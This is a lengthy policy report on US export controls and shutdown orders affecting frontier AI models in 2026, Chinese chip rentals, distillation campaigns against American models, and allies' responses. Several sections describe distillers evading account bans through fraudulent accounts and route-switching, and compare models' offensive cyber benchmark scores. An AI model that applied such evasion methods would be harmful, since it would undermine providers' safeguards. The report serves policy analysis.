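OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. It started with organizations in its Daybreak Access program and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to the model's most powerful cyber abilities.

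By OpenAI's own measure, Astra was much more dangerous than GPT-5.6. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. Yet Astra was due to reach paying customers within days, while GPT-5.6 had been limited to about 20 companies for 13 days.

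Reviewers may have examined Astra earlier, since the framework existed by then and OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests. OpenAI also launched Astra with limits on its cyber abilities, roughly what officials wanted in June. But neither the company nor the government has published enough to show whether Astra went through the 30-day review, so the difference in treatment is hard to explain.

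Even less is public about government review of the models that came later in the fall. Google's Gemini 4 models were on the market by October, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. There are no known reports that officials delayed any of them or limited which customers could use them. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December that it had tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. The framework therefore seems to allow sharing an unreleased model with at least one allied government.

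No further is-informed letter about an AI model has become public since Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. This is only modest evidence that Commerce has sent none, because the letters are private and a letter about an unreleased model would not cause a visible outage.

### Proposals for a statute

On the night of the shutdown in June, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

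The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. The think tank cites the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and would put oversight in a civilian-led framework. One sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, says AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

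Dario Amodei proposed a much broader law in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. It would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei does not support a general pause.

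Export controls could not do most of this. They apply when an item leaves the country or reaches a foreign person, but some of the risks Amodei describes arise inside an American company before it has a customer. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that work has already started under Executive Order 14409 on the hardest technical part of a mandatory system, a government test for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

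Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company was seeking rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic can afford resident evaluators more easily than a startup can. Limiting the law to the most capable models would partly address it. The same objection could also be made to the existing arrangement, since the three leading developers commented on the draft framework and most of their competitors have never seen it.

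Another objection is that a statute would give every future president the power to block models, including presidents who wanted to punish a company or influence what its models tell people. Court review would help, but judges tend to defer to national security claims, and a product could lose its market during a long case. A restriction that expired after a few weeks unless the government justified it in court would reduce the damage. Defenders of the current approach could add that Congress moves slowly, and its definition of dangerous models might be out of date by the time it took effect.

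Even under a new statute, Commerce could skip the new procedure and send a developer a letter, as it did in June, unless Congress also limited ECRA. The Center for American Progress therefore wants the protections it proposes to apply to any restriction on a model, whichever law the government invokes.

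## Chinese access to rented computing and to model outputs

A laboratory in Beijing can benefit from American AI without obtaining an American model's weights. It can rent American chips in another country to train its own model, or it can distill an American model by training on that model's answers to millions of questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip rentals in November 2026, but so far American developers have mostly had to deal with distillation themselves.

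### The rule on rented chips

BIS already required a license to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a site outside China. But until November, US export controls did not stop a data center from giving such a company remote access to the same chips, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. For example, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

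The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and added section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

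Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the rule by not asking questions. BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to find out who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police, because a Chinese retailer could use rented chips to recommend products and later use the same chips to train a language model, and the data center's operator might not be able to tell.

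The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

### How many chips the limit allows

A "significant volume" is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS takes the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train AI models, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

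- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units for each chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 chips

A data center could therefore rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit. (BIS doesn't count the doubled speed that Nvidia also advertises, which relies on skipping some of the zeros in a calculation.) The maximum number of chips falls as each chip gets faster. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the limit.

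This is a small amount of computing by the standards of leading developers. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 758 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights. That rule was more generous in one respect, because it exempted small orders of up to 26,900,000 units per recipient each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, or about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose because the exemption applied to chip shipments, while the new limit applies to computing power that Chinese companies rent.

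A Chinese developer might try to stay under the limit by renting 750 chips at each of 40 data centers. But Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also applies the limit across "linked data centers", which share resources and work together as one. Training a single large model usually requires chips to exchange data constantly, so the developer would have to link the sites, and BIS would count them together. The limit is easier to avoid for work that developers can divide into separate jobs, such as answering customers' questions with a finished model.

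### Why the law treats chips differently

The June order against Anthropic depended on the claim that using a model on a server is an export. The November rule does not depend on a similar claim about using a chip, because the chip itself has left the United States or is about to leave.

| | June order against Anthropic | November rule on chips |
|---|---|---|
| What Commerce controls | Two hosted models | Advanced AI chips, with related software and technology |
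| What requires a license | Giving a foreign person access | Sending chips abroad, or changing their use there, for a restricted data center |
| Who counts as a restricted customer | Any foreign person | Companies based in, or owned from, the listed places |
| Smallest amount covered | Any use | More than 12,000,000 units |

The rule can apply even when the chips do not move. Suppose a data center in Johor buys 2,000 H100s to serve Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The EAR already treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so the data center would need a license. The new use of the chips in Malaysia triggers this requirement, and BIS does not have to show that the company in Shanghai received anything.

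The rule does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because those chips have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals too.

BIS's legal position is weaker for data centers that were already selling more than the limit to Chinese companies. They have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". If neither the chips nor their use has changed since November 19, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer that would require a license. That may be why BIS threatens to restrict future exports instead of declaring the existing service illegal. The threat should still work, because a data center that cannot buy new chips will soon have trouble competing.

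### Objections to the chip rule

BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies. This probably was not an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that officials might share a draft with industry as soon as September, so there seems to have been time to consult. But ECRA lets BIS skip public comment, so the objection is more about policy than law.

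Another complaint is that other agencies wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its rules.) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule may still be lawful, since BIS issued it under its own authority. But BIS's licensing staff will have to decide the applications, and they know better than other agencies which terms exporters can apply in practice.

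A foreign-made server with only a small share of controlled American content is normally outside the EAR, but under this rule a covered American chip inside one still needs a license. Data center operators with several sites must also work out whether those sites count as linked, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The rule may also cost them business. The Business Times reported in late November that data centers in Asia were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Weaker Chinese demand could explain the lower price, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

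### What American developers allege about distillation

Distillation is common and often harmless. For example, a company may train a small, cheap model on the answers of its own large one. American developers object when a competitor secretly trains on their models' answers, in violation of their terms of use.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used its models' outputs in this way. DeepSeek's researchers denied that their R1 model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained some answers written by OpenAI's models.

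Anthropic made more specific accusations in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions over six weeks. Piyush Sharma, who runs an AI security company, said the volume showed that "the goal was clearly replication". The volume alone does not prove that, because Chinese programmers who cannot open accounts may buy access from resellers, which would also produce a lot of traffic through false accounts. Anthropic can examine the questions sent through the accounts for signs of distillation, but outsiders have to rely on its description of them.

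In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said the company had trained its models on advanced Nvidia servers, which it had either newly acquired or used through Thailand. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not reply to a request for comment.

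The dates give some reason for caution about how much Fable contributed to K3. Because of the June shutdown, Moonshot had at most about 25 days of ordinary access to Fable before Kratsios made his accusation on July 22. That would be enough time to collect many answers for the last stages of training, but most of K3's training probably happened earlier. Moonshot may also have used other Claude models.

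Critics respond that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing and art, mostly without permission or payment. Several creators and media organizations are suing them over it. This is a reasonable point about fairness, and it may weaken the developers' claim that distillation is theft. It does not address the security concern that a Chinese developer can acquire abilities such as finding software flaws without developing them from scratch.

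### Bans on Chinese-owned customers

The leading American developers try to block users in China, but a Chinese company can open an office in Singapore and buy access from there. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve, including China. The ban applies wherever the customer operates. Like the BIS chip rule, it is based on who owns the customer as well as where the customer is located.

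A company can adopt an ownership ban without proving that access to its model is an export, since it can generally choose its customers. It can also act much faster than a government. But the ban mostly stops customers who give their real names. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that distillers use false identities and resold accounts, so a developer also has to look for suspicious patterns of use.

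These efforts seem to be having some effect. The Business Times reported that the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

### How much Chinese developers may lose

The chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Losing all access is close to a worst case, because the rule still allows smaller rentals and lets BIS approve larger ones.

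The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the combined pressure as severe. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. That may not be much of a change, since Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, put the existing American lead at six to 12 months in October.

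Chinese developers can also make up for some of the loss by using chips more efficiently. On November 23, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

Restricting chips and preventing distillation should work better together than separately. If the 28.8 million answers that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's campaign were each 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 29 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 15 trillion or more that a large language model may train on. They could improve the model far more than their small share of the data would imply, because developers use such examples late in training to teach difficult skills. But the developer would still need many chips for the rest of the training. A developer with plenty of chips but no access to American models would have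 to produce those examples in slower and more expensive ways.

### Bills, an inquiry and the Entity List

Congress has not yet passed a law on distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill meant to deter foreign companies from copying American models.

Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced a milder bill in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to write voluntary standards for protecting models from distillation by companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

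Harrigan argues that China may be choosing to stay 6 to 12 months behind, copying American models for 5 to 10 percent of what they cost to develop, so that it can overtake American companies if their funding runs out. These figures are a politician's estimates, but a company that can cheaply copy a competitor's work does have less reason to pay for its own research.

Two House committees are also investigating distillation and the use of Chinese models in American products. They announced the inquiry in April.

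Hansen also wants the government to add Chinese laboratories that distill American models to the Entity List, BIS's public list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive items subject to the EAR. Listing could hurt a company that wants American chips or software. It would do less to stop distillation, because a company that already uses false names can keep using them. BIS listed Z.AI in January 2025. If the account in The Business Times is right, Z.AI still depended on distillation so much almost two years later that better safeguards delayed its next model.

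### Why export law is a poor fit for distillation

Export controls depend on whether a particular item is sensitive, but a distiller can learn from answers that are individually harmless, such as how to sort a list or where the error is in a billing program. Even if BIS treated each answer as an export of software or technology, few would need a license for China. The answers become valuable to a competitor when it collects millions of them for training, and the control list has no entry for large quantities of ordinary information.

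Even the 2025 rule on weights, now repealed, did not restrict the sale of model outputs. It took account of training data from other models only in deciding whether a new model's weights needed a license.

BIS could instead regulate how model outputs are used, as it did for chips. It might require a license to supply outputs to anyone the provider knows will use them to train an advanced model for a Chinese company. This rule would mostly forbid sales that Anthropic already refuses to make, since it does not serve companies it can identify as Chinese-owned. If a customer hides its identity, the provider may not know enough to be in breach. The rule could, however, force less careful companies to adopt policies similar to Anthropic's.

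A limit on the number of answers would be easier to avoid than the limit on chips. A cluster large enough to train a leading model is expensive and hard to hide, whereas a distiller can spread its questions across many accounts. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks, or about 27 a day per account. A busy programmer could ask that many questions, so any limit low enough to stop such a campaign would also restrict ordinary customers. The provider has to find connections between the accounts instead, which it can do much better than an export licensing office.

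Even perfect control over accounts would leave some model outputs available. Users routinely post them on public websites, and published material falls outside the EAR. DeepSeek says OpenAI's answers got into its training data this way, and anyone who collects web pages to train a model will pick up some model outputs.

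## Foreign customers, allied governments and open-weight alternatives

Most of the foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 were probably ordinary customers in countries friendly to the United States. Their governments took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American AI, and some customers turned to open-weight models that nobody could switch off.

### What customers and defenders lost

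The direct losses were probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few companies had time to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. No public estimate of the total cost appears to exist.

Some businesses, however, had already built the models into their operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), by two researchers at the University of Surrey in England. Customers who bought access through a large cloud company lost it at the same time, because the order bound Anthropic no matter who resold the model. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, said the loss had seriously affected its Canadian teams.

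British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). No hospital is known to have reported harm to patients.

Cyber defenders had more at stake, since Anthropic meant Mythos 5 for them. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing reached more than 15 countries and included operators of critical infrastructure. But the early partners were mostly American, so few foreign defenders already had the tool, and for most foreign organizations the order delayed access.

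Accounts conflict on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos before the order. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* says the agency received access 11 days before the order and then lost it. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* says ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating on June 18. The second account is more likely, because the European Commission confirmed access only in September.

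American defenders were also affected. Defense One cites a post by *The Economist* saying that the NSA's red teams, which test systems by attacking them, had lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing.

### Reactions from allied governments

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. On June 14 he said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not diversify its suppliers (Gillies and Ma, 2026). Carney, a former central banker, also compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

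The European Commission accepted that powerful models might justify restrictions but objected to being treated like everyone else. *AI takes centre stage at G7* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying, "We are a trusted partner" (Bertuzzi, 2026). The timing was awkward because the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

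In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described AI capability as the central question for national security. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. French politicians mostly called for European alternatives. On June 15 France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026).

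Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France that week and invited Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that the ability to "turn off the switch" would harm American AI companies as well as their European customers, according to *World leaders want American AI*. Modi said that democracies needed unrestricted access to the best models to protect their critical infrastructure, as Silicon Canals reported.

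The meeting seems to have been friendlier than these remarks suggest. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) describes a collaborative mood and a shared concern about China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). They discussed a "trusted partners" system that would give allies access to advanced American models, particularly for cybersecurity, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No formal agreement on such a system appears to have followed.

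### Plans and money

Many of the politicians who called for national or European AI had wanted it before June, so their statements are weak evidence that the shutdown changed policy. The largest spending plans also came before the shutdown.

| Plan | Money | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package | Target of €422 billion in total investment over a decade; sources of finance unconfirmed | June 3, nine days before the order |
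| EU InvestAI program | Aims to raise €200 billion | Before the order |
| British public computing | £2 billion committed; capacity grew about tenfold in a year | Follows a January 2025 plan |
| British Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million to back domestic companies | Investment phase began in April 2026 |
| British AI hardware plan | £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a supercomputer planned for 2030 | June 2026; no known link to the order |
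| Mistral, France's leading AI developer | Reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion | Reported June 16; talks, not a completed sale |

Of these, only the British computing program has clearly turned money into working machines. The EU figure is a target that includes investment by others, and the Commission said it would consult member states about funding. Nolan reports that the EU package would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10 percent of cloud contracts, leaving the rest open to all suppliers.

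Europe's plans have since grown. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an EU plan for four or five "gigafactories", large computing centers with about 100,000 chips each. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The shutdown may have contributed to the increase, but so did years of worry about falling behind.

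Spending on national AI does not necessarily reduce dependence on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Contracts and second suppliers

Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. This data would make it easier to block only foreign users in another shutdown. That would benefit American customers, but German customers, for example, would have to supply more personal data and could still lose access.

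HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for the sudden loss of an important model. A tested replacement offers better protection than contract terms, which can provide for a refund, help with switching or notice of planned changes, but cannot guarantee continued access when the government forbids it. Notice is also of little use when an order takes effect immediately.

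Open-weight developers saw an opportunity. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported within a week that coding models from Canada's Cohere and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu had become second sources for businesses. Shares in Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, rose more than 30 percent, according to *U.S. Anthropic ban opens door for open-source AI, particularly from China*. The rise reflects investors' expectations and does not measure how many customers switched. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reported that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models on their platforms, partly because of costs.

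### Revocable access as a security risk

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that losing access to a leading model can weaken a country's defenses as well as its economy. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The best models are becoming useful in both cyberattack and defense. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65.
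2. The United States can withdraw those models from an ally without warning.
3. Attackers keep similar abilities, because they can download open-weight models or use hosted ones through false accounts.
4. A country can therefore face AI-assisted attacks while its own defenders lack the best tools.

The argument depends on how much defenders gain from the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that a lot of defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, does not need them, and that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. They call the danger "prospective rather than immediate". The June shutdown is consistent with this milder claim, since nobody has publicly tied a successful attack to it.

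They propose that most countries combine cheaper measures rather than train their own leading models. By their figures, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts.

| Measure | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate guarantees of access with the United States | Mostly diplomatic | Washington could override them in an emergency |
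| Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Needs imported chips; the models may be weaker |
| Adapt open-weight models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Does not produce leading cyber abilities |
| Test models and train people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Trained people may move abroad |
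| Share computing centers with other countries | Varies | Partners may disagree about priorities in a crisis |

They also recommend that organizations keep an open-weight fallback and use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, which in practice means the United States and China. A power company that follows this advice fully would have to trust a Chinese service with sensitive data, and might break the terms of an American partnership. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology. A second American supplier is safer in those respects, but a single US order could cover both suppliers.

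Woodward and Rogoyski's satellite example raises doubts about the guarantees they want allies to negotiate. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though a close ally, built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances "are never fully credible". The comparison may overstate how far Europe will go in building its own AI, because a navigation system stays useful for decades, while a leading model can fall behind within months.

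Open-weight models also carry a political risk. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defense of open weights, but the leading closed-model developers were not among the original signatories. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves rather than rely on a website or cloud service. New US restrictions could not erase a copy already in a ministry's data center, though they could affect later versions.

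### Promoting American AI while restricting it

The Trump administration wants allies to buy American AI. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Bertuzzi quotes, aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". An executive order that month created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data center equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with measures such as loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help.

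The Commerce Department runs this program and also sent the June letter. The 2025 order requires the packages to comply with US export controls, including those under ECRA, the statute Commerce relied on in the letter. The program therefore helps participating companies make sales but gives their customers no guarantee that Commerce will let the service continue.

A cautious buyer could accept American hardware more readily than an American hosted model, since chips keep working after US policy changes, though spare parts and upgrades may stop. The buyer could also ask the developer for a copy of the weights. US rules have mostly allowed developers to provide copies since the repeal of 4E091, but leading developers rarely agree to do so.

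Suppose a bank in Frankfurt gains $10 million a year by using a hosted American model instead of the best one it could run itself. If the bank lost access to the hosted model, it would lose $1 million a day. Keeping a tested fallback would cost $2 million a year and reduce that loss to $200,000 a day.

- An 18-day shutdown costs $18 million without the fallback and $3.6 million with it.
- The fallback saves $14.4 million in a shutdown, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of one exceeds 2/14.4, or about 14 percent.
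- Giving up the American model costs $10 million a year. That is better than keeping it with a fallback only if the bank expects to lose access for more than 40 days a year.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a commercial buyer may sensibly keep using American AI while paying for insurance. A government has more reason to worry about timing. It might lose access during a trade dispute with Washington, or just as another country attacks its networks, so the average daily cost could badly understate the damage.

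Commentators disagree about how far foreign customers will turn away from American suppliers. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says only that countries may choose Chinese systems instead. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone could increase American leverage in the short term but reduce allies' dependence later. On that view, the order used up some of the influence the export program is meant to create.

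### How Kimi K3 compares with closed models

A control on American models achieves little if a foreign user can download an equally capable model from elsewhere. The best public test of this concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Moonshot published the weights later that month under a license that imposes obligations on some companies selling access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

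CAISI (2026) tested it together with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and published the results on July 23. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each flaw into an attack. It earns credit for intermediate steps, such as reproducing a crash or gaining control over memory. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run their own commands on the target.

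The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
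| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

The 76 percent figure comes from the assessment's charts, as reported by The Decoder. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern in separate tests. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model in June, but had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

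The two government tests support different conclusions about the gap. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 could not do the most dangerous part of the work. On the simulated network, the gap was mostly in reliability, which an attacker can make up for by trying again. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 65 percent. Real networks are harder because repeated attempts can alert defenders, and the simulation had no active defenders. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely.

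CAISI calls the assessment preliminary. The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table does not show what customers could do with the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A malicious user may find a weaker model that carries out such requests more useful than a stronger one that refuses them.

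That makes the results better evidence for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, than for restricting Fable 5. The results would support restricting Fable 5 only if users could bypass its safeguards and reach abilities that Kimi K3 lacks, a point Anthropic and the government disputed in June.

Running Kimi K3 privately also takes substantial equipment. At one byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. A ministry or a well-funded intelligence service could afford that. A small company would probably rent access from a host and again depend on a provider that could cut it off.

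### How much time a restriction can buy

Closed models seem to lead open-weight models by a matter of months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months earlier for most of 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance. It published the paper before testing Kimi K3 in the same way.

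If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, an open-weight model would have matched its cyber abilities between August and November. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict this, because Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances.

Newer models leave the size of the gap uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench in September suggests that closed models had pulled further ahead of Kimi K3, but the test cannot measure ability beyond a perfect score. GLM-5.4, an open model, can match Kimi K3 if Z.AI's claims are right, but no comparable government test of its cyber abilities appears to be public.

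A few months' lead can be valuable because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model that can exploit them. But this works only if the defenders have access. The June order took Mythos 5 away from power companies and banks as well as potential attackers, so the 18 days it gained were mostly wasted. Giving vetted defenders, including those in allied countries, early access while keeping the strongest abilities from the public would make better use of the lead.

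A restriction could also lengthen the lead if it prevented competitors from distilling American models. The June order probably did little to prevent this. It blocked Moonshot's use of Fable for less than three weeks, and Kimi K3 appeared 15 days after Fable came back.

### Who switches to open models

Critics of restrictions argue that they drive users to models with less supervision. Gomes predicts that users denied access will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that bans are hard to enforce, but it concerned employers' rules, not export controls.

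Others doubt that export controls can work for long. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls cannot stop leading AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it at home. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control and recommends several layers, including limits on access to running models. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that banning Fable while selling China the chips to build its own version was a gift to China.

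Defenders of restrictions can answer that Kimi K3 was far behind on the tasks that caused the most concern, and that a temporary lead is still worth protecting. The encryption controls of the 1990s eventually failed, but they delayed the spread of strong encryption for years.

Both sides may be right about different users. A programmer in Vancouver who needs help with a billing system can switch to an open-weight model with little loss, and Anthropic loses a customer. An attacker who needs working exploits for a modern browser would have found Kimi K3 a poor substitute in July. A broad restriction therefore drives away harmless users most easily, though it also delays some dangerous ones. The provider also loses the chance to watch users who leave, since nobody has to monitor a model on a private server.

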